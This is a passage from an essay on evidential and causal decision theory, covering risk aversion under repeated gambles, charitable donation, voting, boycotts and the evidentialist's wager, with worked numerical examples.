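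Another is Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, which gives less weight to good outcomes that are unlikely. If an agent squares the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, the 1/37 chance of saving 38 people gets a weight of 1/37², and the gamble is worth about 0.03 lives. Squaring is the same as valuing a gamble by the average result of the worse of two independent plays.

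Wilkinson argues that an evidentialist can't keep this caution in moral decisions. Many other people, or agents elsewhere, face choices with similar stakes and odds. If her choice is evidence about theirs, under EDT she is in effect choosing between many certain rescues and many gambles. An impartial altruist counts the people saved elsewhere in full. As the number of independent gambles grows, the average result approaches 1.03 lives per gamble, by the law of large numbers. With enough gambles, even a cautious agent should prefer them to the certain rescues.

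The number of repetitions needed depends on the kind of caution. Wilkinson says that after 1,000, the gamble is slightly better by both of the measures above. That is correct for the square root, where about 360 repetitions are enough. But with squared probabilities, 1,000 gambles are worth only about 917 certain rescues, and it takes about 16,500 for the gambles to be better. The odds make this less surprising. With 1,000 spins, there is still about a 47 percent chance of saving fewer than 1,000 people, and with 16,500 spins there is about a 29 percent chance of saving fewer than 16,500.

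The error doesn't affect the form of Wilkinson's argument, but it shows how many linked agents the argument may require. Suppose everyone else would save the one person if she did, and her gambling makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to gamble. For her to expect 16,500 gambles, about 1.65 million people would have to face the same choice. She would need fewer if many would gamble anyway, since her choice would then add less to the overall risk.

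Some kinds of caution persist through any finite number of repetitions. An agent with an exponential utility function, such as 1 − 2^(−*v*), values each independent gamble at the same number of certain lives however many others there are, so if she rejects one gamble, she also rejects a million of them. An agent may also value even a 99.9999 percent chance of a better result much less than a sure one. And when two options save the same number of people on average, repetition gives a cautious agent no reason to switch to the riskier one. Wilkinson accepts these limits, and the full conclusion requires infinitely many linked agents.

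A causalist can make a similar argument from the long series of decisions in her own life. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* examines arguments of this kind. EDT adds many more repetitions, since it also counts other people's decisions.

The argument works best if the gambles turn out independently of one another, but many of the risks altruists take are linked. Suppose 1,000 donors each pay for doses of a new drug that works either for everybody or for nobody. Their gifts don't average out to a predictable result, because they all succeed or fail together. Wilkinson replies that the law of large numbers still holds if outcomes become less closely linked as the agents become more distant. That is plausible for distant civilisations, but less so for donors who read the same research and support the same programmes. Their correlated choices can make the shared risk larger.

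Wilkinson leaves open which premise to give up. Someone who finds it absurd to let a person drown for the sake of the gamble can treat the argument as a reason to reject EDT. For decisions that affect only people on Earth, she probably doesn't have to choose, because there are too few independent decisions with strong enough links.

### People who can influence one another

Oesterheld thinks ordinary causal cooperation usually matters more than acausal dependence between people on Earth. Leslie and Nate Soares think such dependence matters in everyday life, and Gary Drescher argues that it gives even egoists a reason to behave altruistically. Ahmed and Paul Almond think it is rarely relevant.

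Oesterheld first argues that weak correlations between agents' choices matter only when there are very many of them, and Earth's population is small compared with the number of agents a very large universe might contain. This is a good reason to expect less from correlation on Earth, but correlation with a few million people can still be enough to matter when an act requires little sacrifice and could do a lot of good.

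Another of Oesterheld's arguments is about evolution. People have long lived among relatives and neighbours who resemble them, so reasoning from similarity could have helped them cooperate. Since most people don't seem to reason this way, it may not have been very useful. This argument seems weaker because, as Oesterheld also points out, evolution could have made people directly inclined to help those who resemble them. They would then get many of the same benefits without reasoning about correlation, so the correlation could still have been important.

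The most convincing argument is that people can usually influence one another. They deal with the same people repeatedly, and rarely play a single prisoner's dilemma with a near-copy they will never meet again. Successful strategies for repeated games tend to start by cooperating and defect only after the other side does. A selfish causalist can follow such a strategy, and an altruist can also make agreements and ask others what they plan to do.

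The donors in the dialogue reach a similar view about their own case. They use an online poll of favourite charities and rough figures for past donations to estimate how much correlation matters. They guess that the most popular option, a fund for new charities, would receive about $3 million and that additional money there would then do a little less good. One of them first thought that correlation between donors was a medium-to-large problem but later called it small to medium.

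Neyman's partner in the dialogue argues that a donor who expects her favourite charity to have enough money should give everything to the next best one. Neyman replies that other donors may reason the same way and leave the favourite underfunded. But a reader points out that donors don't all give at once. If most people give in December and January, larger funders can ask charities in February how much they received and make up any shortfall. Neyman notes that the correlation would cause little trouble if every charity published a running total and donors paid attention to it.

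## Can correlation justify voting or boycotting when one act changes nothing?

A donor can usually expect each dollar to do some good, but a candidate who wins by 10,000 votes would also have won by 9,999. Economists call the goods that votes and boycotts produce "lumpy", because contributions achieve nothing until there are enough of them, and any beyond that number add nothing. Each contributor therefore usually makes a sacrifice without affecting the result, even when everyone is better off if enough people contribute.

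### The chance of tipping the balance

Peter Singer, Derek Parfit, Shelly Kagan and others have given a causal reply. A person rarely knows whether her contribution will be decisive, so she should multiply her small chance of being decisive by the large difference she would then make.

Chignell (2020), in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*, imagines a fast-food company that sells just under 20 million chicken sandwiches a month. One bird makes about 20 sandwiches, so the company orders a million birds. If monthly sales fall below 19.9 million, it orders 5,000 fewer birds, and another 5,000 fewer for each further drop of 100,000 sandwiches. A customer who goes without a sandwich therefore saves either 5,000 birds or none. If she has no idea how close sales are to a threshold, her chance of triggering a cut is 1 in 100,000. Her expected saving is 5,000/100,000 = 1/20 of a chicken,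 the amount in one sandwich.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, rejects this reply. Customers may know a threshold is far away, because companies keep buffers of spare stock. In Chignell's example, monthly sales have stayed between 19.9 and 20 million for ten years, and the company throws out or gives away what it doesn't sell. Suppose sales follow a bell curve with an average of 19.95 million and a standard deviation of 10,000. The customer's chance of triggering a cut is then about 1 in 7 billion, and she can expect to save less than a millionth of a chicken. Suppliers, farmers and hatcheries may have buffers too, which would lower the figure further.

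This estimate depends on her being nearly certain that the old pattern will continue. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it will break down and leave sales anywhere across several thresholds, she can expect to save at least 0.01 × 1/20 = 1/2,000 of a chicken. That is more than 600 times the previous figure, but only a hundredth of the figure from the simple averaging argument.

Other critics doubt that the causal reply covers every case. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference, while others have a chance so small that for practical purposes they make none. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, argues that not all collective problems involve thresholds, and that expected value does not solve all of those that do.

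### What one vote is worth

Elections have a clear threshold, and Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, uses them to defend the causal reply. Suppose Daisy is a better candidate than Donald, and her victory would bring an average benefit of *b* to each of *N* citizens. Let *d* be the chance that one more vote for her makes or breaks a tie, and *c* the cost of voting. A coin toss settles ties, so a decisive vote raises her chance of winning by only one half. Voting is worthwhile when

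½ × *b* × *N* × *d* > *c*.

If *d* is at least 1/*N*, it is enough for *b* to be more than twice *c*.

Barnett argues that *d* is often that large. Suppose a million other people vote, and Daisy is the favourite but has a 10 percent chance of losing. Favourites who lose tend to lose narrowly, so Barnett assumes that in at least half of these cases she comes within ten points of Donald. She then has at least a 5 percent chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. This range contains about 50,000 possible totals, and a tie should be at least as likely as any of the others because it is closest to the forecast. The chance of a tie is therefore at least 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), Ord makes a similar argument for single-level elections that aren't foregone conclusions.

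Some philosophers had reached far smaller figures by treating each vote as an independent toss of a slightly biased coin. In Jason Brennan's example, 122 million people vote, each has a 50.5 percent chance of choosing the better candidate, and her victory is worth $33 billion. A vote for her then has an expected value of $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰. Barnett points out that if each voter's chance were exactly 50 percent, the expected value would exceed a million dollars. The model is flawed because it treats a one-point lead as certain victory and ignores possible polling error.

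*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) gives more realistic estimates of the chance that one vote decides an American presidential election, from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates that, a week before the 2008 election, the chance was about 1 in 10 million in four swing states and 1 in 60 million for the average voter. To a selfish voter who would gain $10,000 from the right result, a 1 in 10 million chance is worth a tenth of a cent. But if the result is worth $10 to each of 320 million people, an altruist can value the same chance at $320.

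This defence is much weaker in a safe state, where one candidate is almost sure to win. A vote there decides the presidency only if the state is tied and the national result depends on that state. A forecaster who posts as pakremp applied the same method to the 2016 election. The table combines some of those estimates with two assumptions about the stakes. The higher assumption, $500 a person, is Barnett's figure for a president who spends tax revenue 5 percent more efficiently.

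| State in 2016 | Chance that one vote decides the presidency | Value of a vote at $10 a person | Value of a vote at $500 a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 1 in 1 million | $3,200 | $160,000 |
| New Jersey | 1 in 400 million | $8 | $400 |
| California | 1 in 7 billion | $0.46 | $23 |
| Oklahoma | 1 in 30 billion | $0.11 | $5 |

If voting takes $50 worth of someone's time, the causal case for it fails in California and Oklahoma even at the higher stakes. In New Jersey, whether it succeeds depends on how much better one candidate is.

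Parfit, whom Barnett quotes, objects to the view some people hold that all such tiny chances can be ignored. He says that an engineer who ignored one-in-a-million risks in every component of a nuclear reactor would soon cause a catastrophe.

### A vote as evidence about other votes

In *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024), Sam Fullhart argues that EDT gives the safe-state voter a better reason to vote. Her vote can't affect the count in a swing state, but many people there resemble her, and whatever leads her to vote or stay home probably influences them too. The better candidate is therefore more likely to win given that she votes.

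As early as 1991, the political scientist Robert Grafstein used EDT to explain why people vote. According to Wikisum's *Grafstein*, he found the usual calculation problematic because it requires an individual's vote to causally affect the outcome. Ahmed argued briefly in 2014 that EDT can make voting in a national election rational.

Fullhart doesn't estimate how strong the correlation is, but an example shows what it could do. Suppose Anna supports Daisy and lives in a safe state, and assume that:

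- One swing state has a million Daisy supporters who may or may not vote. Each extra vote from them raises her chance of becoming president by one in a million.
- Her victory is worth $10 to each of 320 million people, so each extra vote in the swing state is worth $3,200.
- Another 20 million undecided supporters live in safe states, where their votes change nothing.
- Voting costs each person $50.

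If Anna's Δ with each of these 21 million people is 0.001, her vote is evidence of 1,000 more votes in the swing state, worth $3.2 million, and 20,000 more in safe states. Those 21,000 people bear a total cost of $1.05 million, which an impartial altruist has to count. The net gain is $2.15 million, far more than Anna's own $50 cost, so she should vote under EDT. Under CDT, she should stay at home.

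Correlation changes an impartial altruist's decision here because Anna's own vote does no good, while the votes linked to it in the swing state do a great deal. Correlation can also count against voting. If Daisy's victory were worth only $3 a person, the 1,000 swing-state votes would be worth $960,000, less than the total cost to the people whose votes are linked to Anna's.

The argument is weaker if Anna follows the rule "vote in a swing state, but stay at home in a safe one", a possibility Fullhart doesn't discuss. If similar supporters follow the same rule, those in the swing state will vote, so her staying at home isn't evidence that they will stay at home too. All of them have reason to prefer this rule to voting everywhere, because it gets the same result and saves 20 million people $50 each. An evidentialist who stays at home only because her state is safe may therefore lose no evidence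 that Daisy will win. Fullhart's argument works better for a voter whose decision depends on something she shares with swing-state voters, such as how much she cares about the election.

If too many people followed this rule, their states would stop being safe. Edlin and colleagues describe a feedback that limits the problem. As turnout falls, each remaining vote becomes more likely to be decisive, which gives socially minded people more reason to vote. A causalist can take this into account without appealing to correlation.

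### Polls as rival evidence

One objection is that Anna already knows so much from polls and past results that her own vote gives her almost no further evidence about how others will vote. This resembles the tickle defence, except that the evidence making her choice uninformative is about other people. Fullhart replies that the result in swing states is still uncertain, and that many voters don't know what the polls show. More information can also strengthen the link between her choice and theirs, for instance if Anna discovers that she has voted for the winner in every past election, or that other voters are weighing the same considerations as she is.

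The numbers support this reply if Anna can treat herself as a typical member of the group. Suppose she starts out thinking any level of turnout among the undecided supporters is equally likely, and then learns accurately what *n* of them will do. Her Δ with each of the others is then 1/(*n* + 3), by the same sample-of-one reasoning that justifies some false consensus. That is about 0.001 after a survey of 1,000 people, and about 0.000001 even after a survey of a million.

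With a link of one in a million, her vote is evidence of one extra vote in the swing state, worth $3,200, and 20 in safe states. Those 21 votes cost $1,050 in total, leaving a net gain of $2,150. This is more than the $50 cost of her own vote, so she should still vote. In this example, voting is worthwhile as long as Δ exceeds about 1 in 43 million.

The weak point is the assumption that she is typical. The people in the swing state know their votes might count, while she knows hers almost certainly won't. If she votes only because she accepts an argument about correlation, her vote is mainly evidence about others who accept it.

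### Correlated opponents

Anna's vote may also be evidence about Donald's supporters. A tax plan that motivates her to vote for Daisy may motivate others to vote for Donald. Fullhart admits that this could cancel the good news about Daisy's supporters, but thinks it unlikely that the same motives would bring out exactly as many people on each side. And many collective problems have no large group of opponents.

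But Anna's decision can change even if the opposing votes only partly cancel out. Suppose Donald has as many undecided supporters as Daisy in each kind of state, and voting costs them $50 too. If Anna's link with Donald's supporters is more than about half as strong as her link with Daisy's, the additional votes cost more than they are worth. For that to happen at stakes of $500 a person, her link with Donald's supporters would have to be about 99 percent as strong.

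If the link with Donald's supporters is stronger, Anna's vote is evidence that Daisy will lose. Fullhart accepts a case of this kind, in which a member of a minority should abstain because her abstaining is a sign that even more of the other side's supporters will abstain. The two sides are unlikely to balance exactly, but that doesn't show that the difference favours Daisy. Enthusiasm for Daisy would probably bring out more of her own supporters, while news that the race is close could bring out both sides equally.

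### The voter who always backs the loser

EDT can even recommend voting for the worse candidate. Fullhart imagines an undecided voter who chooses more or less at random and discovers that she has always voted for the loser. Given her record, the better candidate is more likely to win if she votes for the worse one, so EDT recommends that she do so. Fullhart finds this odd but unsurprising for a theory that bases decisions on evidence, and adds that most people can't be in this position, because negative correlations across a whole group are limited.

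The voter also has good reasons to distrust her record. If 100 million people voted at random between two equally strong candidates, nearly 100,000 of them would back the loser ten times in a row by luck. If she now votes for Donald because of her record, she is also no longer choosing the way she did when she built it. The correlation would continue only if it had some source that also affected this new way of choosing.

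### Has anyone measured the link?

Nobody seems to have measured how much evidence one person's decision to vote gives her about other people's decisions. Fullhart cites research showing that people's party loyalties and votes are highly correlated with those of others in their demographic group. But Anna already knows her own age, education and party, so she needs to know how much evidence her decision adds to those facts, which the research doesn't measure.

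Forecasters have estimated correlations between whole states. In a model of the 2024 presidential election, Chernov and colleagues find that two factors explain most of the variation in voters' preferences. Leaving out correlations between states can shift a candidate's forecast chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points. An unexpected result in New Jersey may therefore be good evidence about Pennsylvania, but one person's vote is very little evidence that New Jersey's result will be unexpected.

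The usual experiment, persuading randomly chosen people to vote, wouldn't help either, because their votes would reflect the persuasion and not the motives they share with others. A more direct study would follow voters like Anna through many elections and check whether turnout in swing states was higher when they voted. But presidential elections happen only every four years, so it could not detect a link of one in a million. Because the required link is so small, its strength may matter less than whether it favours the right candidate, and neither is known.

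### Boycotts and faith in other people

Boycotts avoid the problem of rival voters, but they may need a much stronger link because of buffers. Suppose Chignell's company has 5 million regular customers who each buy about four sandwiches a month, and sales are at 19.95 million. If a customer who gives up chicken has a Δ of 0.005 with each of the others, she can expect about 25,000 more of them to give it up. Monthly sales would then fall by 100,000 sandwiches, and the company would order 5,000 fewer birds each month. If Δ is below 0.0025 and the customers decide mostly independently, the buffer probably absorbs the whole change.

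A weaker link could still matter if it came from the chance of a mass movement. If giving up chicken makes a complete boycott more likely by one in a thousand, Δ is only 0.001, but the customer can expect to save 1,000 birds a month.

Chignell imagines a woman called Hope who already believes that buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, perhaps because it would make her complicit. She may still lose her resolve if she thinks her boycott achieves nothing. Chignell considers whether she could accept that her abstaining is strong evidence that many other people will abstain too. He finds it unclear whether there is any evidence for this, so he thinks she shouldn't believe it outright. But he argues that she may be morally justified in taking it on faith, much as Kant defended faith in God as a protection against despair.

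Even if nobody around Hope follows her example, people elsewhere or in the future may come to see the force of her reasons. Chignell compares her to a slaveholder in the late seventeenth century who frees the people he inherited, long before many others do the same.

This may help Hope keep a commitment she already has, but it gives an undecided customer little reason to start. An expected-value calculation needs a credence based on evidence, so she can't raise the value of abstaining by adopting a more encouraging one. Sales also stayed steady for ten years, though some customers must have given up chicken in that time, which is some evidence that the short-term link is weak.

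### Why not do what everyone should do?

A person can also justify contributing by asking what everyone should do and then doing her share. If all 5 million customers gave up chicken, the company would stop ordering its million birds a month. Following this rule requires no estimate of correlation, but it can mean a pointless sacrifice when few others will take part. Fullhart calls the rule "idealistic" and CDT "pragmatic". EDT lies between them, because under EDT a person should do her part only if enough others will probably do as she does.

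The rule also depends on how the act is described. Anna should act differently under "everyone should vote" than under "everyone in a swing state should vote", and the second may produce the same government with less effort. Under EDT, she asks what her decision indicates given her actual reasons for it, which is a more definite question, although she may not know the answer.

Sometimes neither approach adds anything to the causal calculation. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) observes that the best arguments against an individual contribution often apply equally to a group contribution. If only 10,000 of the company's customers could be persuaded to stop, they would reduce sales by 40,000 sandwiches, and the buffer would absorb the whole reduction. As far as the birds are concerned, the group would then have no more reason to boycott than one member does.

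Some philosophers say that taking part in a collective effort matters morally even if one's own part makes no difference. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, replies that we first need an account of how an individual act can help, which other moral considerations can then build on. EDT doesn't provide one. It may justify Anna's vote as evidence that Daisy will win, but it doesn't show that the vote helps Daisy win.

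## If the right decision theory is uncertain, should the larger stakes decide?

An altruist who isn't sure whether EDT or CDT is right could hedge by weighing what is at stake under each theory instead of following only the likelier one. If many other agents decide as she does, far more is at stake under EDT than under CDT. Hedging may then lead her to follow EDT even if she thinks it is probably wrong. MacAskill and colleagues call this argument the evidentialist's wager.

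Anna's vote in a safe state was worth $2.15 million under EDT with a link of 0.001 and wasted $50 under CDT. If she multiplies each amount by her credence in the theory, she should vote as long as her credence in EDT is above 1 in 43,000. With a link of only one in a million, her credence in EDT would have to be above 2.3 percent.

### The wager in numbers

MacAskill and colleagues use a version of Newcomb's problem called Moral Newcomb, in which the prizes are doses of a cure for a fatal disease. Box A certainly holds one dose. Box B holds ten if a 99 percent reliable predictor foresaw that the player would take only Box B, and otherwise it is empty. Each dose saves a life, so by EDT the options are worth:

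- Taking only Box B: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives
- Taking both boxes: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1 lives

Taking one box is therefore 8.8 lives better under EDT. Under CDT, taking both is one life better, because it adds the dose in Box A whatever Box B holds.

Suppose the player has credence *p* in EDT and the rest in CDT. If she weights each difference by her credence in the theory, she should take one box when 8.8*p* > 1 − *p*, which is when *p* is above about 10 percent. If *p* is only 1 percent, the case for one box has a weight of 0.088 and the case for both has a weight of 0.99. The stakes under EDT would have to be 11.25 times as large, or 99 lives, for the two to balance.

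Correlated agents can raise the stakes under EDT to the 99 lives needed. Suppose other altruists face the same problem, and each is 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each of them then adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT. Her own boxes account for 8.8 of the 99 lives, so the others have to account for 90.2, which takes 1,025 agents. With more than 1,025, she should take one box despite being 99 percent confident in CDT. The stakes under CDT remain at one life, because she has no causal influence on what the others do. The argument works only for an altruist, because a selfish player would gain nothing from doses in other people's boxes.

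MacAskill came up with the central argument, and Oesterheld, Shulman and Treutlein each discovered it independently. Treutlein (2018) had outlined, in *Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality*, three wagers for taking into account correlations with agents across a very large universe. Hedging doesn't inherently favour EDT; MacAskill (2016) had argued in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty* that accounting for uncertainty about decision theories gives strong new reasons to prefer the causal approach. The later argument favours EDT because of the number of correlated agents.

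The wager matters only when the two theories disagree, so it changes nothing for an impartial altruist in the helping game. The argument also applies to FDT, which, like EDT, recommends taking one box and counts agents she can't influence. Someone who thinks the letter about termites refutes EDT could therefore give EDT no credence and still face a wager between CDT and FDT.

### Reasons to hedge

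The wager fails if a person should do what the correct decision theory recommends, whatever she believes about which theory is correct. MacAskill and colleagues give three arguments against this view.

One argument uses cases in which the options are equally good under one theory but not the other. Suppose Box A holds $980,000, and Box B holds $1 million if a 99 percent accurate predictor foresaw that the player would take only Box B. Both options are then worth $990,000 under EDT, but taking both boxes is $980,000 better under CDT. Someone with 90 percent credence in EDT should surely take both, because she loses nothing if EDT is right. Now suppose Box A is empty. The options are equally good under CDT, but taking only Box B is $980,000 better under EDT, so someone with 90 percent credence in CDT should take only Box B. Neither theory alone requires both choices.

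These cases don't establish hedging, however, because a person could make both choices without comparing the stakes. She could follow the theory she considers likelier and use the other only to break ties.

MacAskill's argument from stakes is more direct. In his first case, a transparent box holds a stick of gum, and an opaque box holds a million doses of a cure if the predictor foresaw that the player would take only the opaque box. Leaving the gum seems sensible. In the second, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds a million doses and a stick of gum if the predictor foresaw that she would take only that box. Leaving a million doses behind for a stick of gum seems reckless. In both cases, EDT recommends taking only the opaque box and CDT recommends taking both boxes, so a person who wants to choose differently in the two cases has to consider the stakes.

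The second case requires a practically infallible predictor. If the predictor were only 99 percent reliable, taking one box would save an expected 990,000 lives and taking both would save 1,010,000, so EDT would recommend both boxes too.

MacAskill and colleagues also ran a survey with other researchers and found that people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT. This fits hedging, but it could also be because some people suspect that their choice affects the earlier prediction. Even a causalist who gave that a small chance would leave a stick of gum behind to improve the odds of a million doses. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes one study in which most people took one box and another in which most took both, and suggests that the results differed because the second study ruled out backwards causation more firmly. A survey about stakes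 would need the same precaution to be good evidence for hedging.

The remaining argument is about paying for information. Before she chooses in Moral Newcomb, the player can pay $5 to read a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. She does best to skip the book and take one box if EDT is correct, or both boxes if CDT is correct. So if she should only do what the correct theory recommends, she should never buy the book. With lives at stake, refusing to spend $5 seems absurd, and a hedger can explain why. If she has 1 percent credence in EDT and knows of no correlated agents, she will take both boxes unless she reads the book. The book has a 1 percent chance of changing her choice and so saving 8.8 lives by EDT's reckoning, which makes it worth 0.088 lives in expectation.

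The book example is the most persuasive of these cases, since nobody needs a view about Newcomb's problem to see the point of reading the book. But as MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge, the example shows only that some sense of "ought" takes uncertainty about decision theory into account. They find it plausible that anyone who accepts this should also accept hedging.

### Uncertainty about hedging itself

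A hedger needs a rule for combining decision theories, and she may be unsure about that rule too. She could combine the theories in a causal way or an evidential way. She should also give some credence to My Favourite Theory, the rule of following whichever theory she considers most likely. Someone who follows this rule and is 99 percent confident in CDT takes both boxes whatever the stakes. She needs a third-order rule to choose between hedging and My Favourite Theory, but she may be unsure about that rule as well, and so on without end.

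MacAskill and colleagues consider this regress a major challenge and assume that it has some solution. They argue that My Favourite Theory is less attractive here than in ethics. People who resist hedging between moral theories often do so because they doubt that anyone can compare stakes across those theories, and stakes are easier to compare across decision theories. This weakens one reason for accepting My Favourite Theory but doesn't justify giving it zero credence.

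It is also unclear what kind of "ought" applies to someone who hedges between decision theories. Writers on moral uncertainty often say that the true moral theory determines what a person morally ought to do, while rationality determines how she should hedge. EDT and CDT are already theories of rationality, so this distinction doesn't carry over to uncertainty between them. One could treat "maximise the total good, by EDT" and "maximise the total good, by CDT" as two different moral theories. That would help an altruist but wouldn't cover every case of uncertainty between EDT and CDT.

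Baker (2024) describes a stricter answer in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, a "hard externalist" view on which no higher-order norms govern choice under uncertainty about decision theory. This view stops the regress but also rules out the wager, and it implies that someone who refuses to spend $5 on the book makes no mistake. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people ought to hedge. They conclude only that if an altruist ought to hedge, she should usually do what EDT recommends.

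### Putting both theories on one scale

To say that more is at stake under EDT, one has to measure the stakes under both theories in the same unit. Finding such a unit is a notorious problem in ethics. Suppose someone is torn between a theory that requires her to sacrifice one person to save five and a theory that forbids it. Neither theory provides a way to compare the good of saving four more lives with the wrong of killing.

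Decision theories are easier to compare because they take the agent's values as given and prescribe how to act on them. EDT and CDT use different probabilities, but neither determines how much a life is worth. MacAskill and colleagues therefore propose using one value function for both. An altruist whose moral view makes ten lives ten times as valuable as one would use those values in both calculations. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, takes a similar approach to ethics by looking for classes of moral theories whose shared principles are strong enough to support comparisons between them.

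Some decision theorists derive values from preferences instead of taking them from a moral view. They use representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected value. These theorems construct the value function from the preferences. An evidentialist and a causalist have different preferences when they suppose that they perform a certain act, but their preferences need not differ when they suppose only something trivially true, such as that it will either rain or not rain. A very general theorem by James Joyce allows a value function to be constructed from preferences on a single supposition, so the trivial supposition can provide a function that both theories share.

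A critic might object that this choice of scale predetermines the result, as it can when we compare total utilitarianism, which values the sum of everyone's welfare, with average utilitarianism, which values the average. Suppose we set their scales so that they agree about a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, giving everyone one more unit of welfare is then a billion times as valuable under the total view as under the average view. Someone hedging between the two would almost always follow the total view, simply because of how we set the scales. Similarly, the shared value function makes EDT and CDT agree when there are no acausal links, and the stakes under EDT then grow as we add correlated agents.

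MacAskill and colleagues reply that their scale can also make the stakes lower under EDT, and illustrate this with the Evil Twin case. Box A holds $10,000 for an effective charity, and Box B holds $20,000 for the same charity if the 99 percent reliable predictor predicted that the player would take only Box B. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money and always chooses as she does. He gives his winnings to an anti-charity, where each dollar cancels the good done by one of her dollars.

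| Stakes | Without the twin | With the twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, in favour of one box | $9,600 | $4,800 |
| CDT, in favour of both boxes | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Credence in EDT needed to take one box | 51% | 68% |

Evil Twin shows that EDT doesn't always have more at stake, whereas total utilitarianism always has at least as much at stake as average utilitarianism on the one-person scale. But this reply is less reassuring than it seems, because MacAskill and colleagues also hold that cases like Evil Twin are rare. If they are right, EDT will still prevail almost every time the theories conflict. The better defence is that an altruist who already knows what she values doesn't have to choose a scale. She would need a special reason to count a life for less when she calculates by EDT.

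Another proposal from the literature on moral uncertainty is to rescale each theory statistically, so that no theory can dominate merely because its numbers are larger. Moral Newcomb has only two options, so after rescaling, EDT and CDT would have equal amounts at stake however many agents were correlated with the player, and she would follow the likelier theory. Baker rejects statistical rescaling of moral theories because it makes decisions insensitive to the stakes. Anyone persuaded by the case of the million doses and the gum has the same reason to reject it here.

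### How many correlated agents, and in which direction

The number of agents required is small compared with the number who may exist. MacAskill and colleagues cite estimates by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length, and that people who spread into space or live digitally could live 10³⁴ or even 10⁵⁴ years in total. Few of them will meet a predictor who offers doses of a cure, but some may face similar problems. If the player gives only a one in a million chance to there being 10¹⁶ future people, and thinks that one in a million of those would face a similar enough problem, the expected number who would face one is still 10,000. That is nearly ten times as many as she needs if each link is 1 percentage point.

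The strength of the links is harder to defend than the number of people. A player who takes one box because of the wager is hedging. She cares about strangers and takes EDT seriously without being convinced by it. Her choice is therefore evidence mainly about the choices of other hedgers with similar credences, and nobody knows how common they will be.

Some agents may also be anti-correlated with her, with a negative Δ. If they matter more than the correlated agents, EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes, so even an altruist who was virtually certain of EDT should take both.

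MacAskill and colleagues expect correlated agents to outnumber anti-correlated ones by ordinary induction, unless the player has some reason to think she is special. Wilkinson develops the same point. A person knows of at least one agent who reasons as she does, herself, and she has probably met others who reason somewhat like her. Many people choose differently from her, but their choices are usually independent of hers rather than opposed to them. She would be in a surprisingly special position if most agents she has never met tended to do the opposite of what she does. Oesterheld's limit on negative links within a group also supports this view.

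MacAskill and colleagues add that an exact balance between the two kinds of agent would be a striking coincidence, so the stakes under EDT will be large in one direction or the other. This argument is weaker, because the stakes under EDT depend on what the player believes, not on the true numbers. Suppose she knows that a million agents are linked to her, but not whether each link is plus or minus 1 percentage point. For simplicity, assume that all the links have the same sign.

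| Her credence that the links are positive | Additional agents she expects to take one box if she does | What EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | −200 | Both boxes, by about 1,750 lives |
| 50% | 0 | One box, by 8.8 lives |
| 51% | 200 | One box, by about 1,770 lives |

If she has no idea which kind is more common, the other agents add nothing to the stakes, even though one kind almost certainly is more common. A credence of 51 percent is enough to restore the wager, so even a quite weak argument from induction can succeed. But when her credence is close to 50 percent, a shift of two percentage points reverses the recommendation in the table. The wager is much safer if she can say why she expects positive links.

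Agents like the evil twin pose a separate problem because they choose as the altruist does but want the opposite. With the amounts in that case, two such twins would reduce the stakes under EDT to zero, and with three or more, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. The result therefore depends on whether agents who decide alike tend to want similar things. They probably do to some extent, since an altruist knows of at least one agent, herself, who has both her way of deciding and her values.

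### Infinite worlds

Several leading theories in cosmology imply that the universe is infinite and contains infinitely many copies of every agent. This seems to guarantee enough correlated agents, but it makes value hard to add up. The player's copies save ten lives each if they all take one box and one life each if they all take both. The total is infinite either way, and in ordinary arithmetic the two infinities are equal, so EDT seems to be indifferent between the two choices.

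MacAskill and colleagues avoid this result with Frank Arntzenius's principle of Expected Catching Up. The principle applies to a region of space and time that starts around the player and grows without limit. If one of her two options has the higher expected value within the region at every size beyond a certain point, that option is better overall.

As the region grows, it takes in more correlated agents, so the stakes under EDT grow without limit while the stakes under CDT stay the same. If the player gives EDT any credence above zero, it eventually outweighs CDT. The argument doesn't require the two theories to share a value function, because even if a life counted a thousand times as much under CDT, EDT would prevail in a larger region. It does assume that correlated agents outnumber anti-correlated ones in every sufficiently large region.

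Expected Catching Up makes value depend on where people are. Suppose every third person is happy in an endless row of people, numbered from the player outwards. There are infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones, so we can rearrange the same people until two in every three are happy. The principle implies that the rearranged world is better, though nobody in it is better or worse off.

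This conflicts with the Pareto principle that two worlds with the same people are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. MacAskill and colleagues show that the conflict affects the wager directly. Moving the people saved by anti-correlated agents closer to the player than those saved by correlated agents can make Expected Catching Up recommend taking both boxes, even though the same people are saved with the same probabilities.

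Giving up Expected Catching Up also has a drawback. Amanda Askell has shown that Pareto and some other very plausible assumptions imply that a great many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other. MacAskill and colleagues therefore conclude only that someone who wants to avoid widespread incomparability will probably accept a view that supports the wager, such as Expected Catching Up or Bostrom's proposal to represent infinite values with numbers that can be compared and multiplied by probabilities. Wilkinson relies on a related principle, Expansionism, which ranks one world above another only if it comes out ahead in growing regions around every starting point. The ranking then no longer depends on putting the player at the centre, but it still depends on how people are distributed in space.

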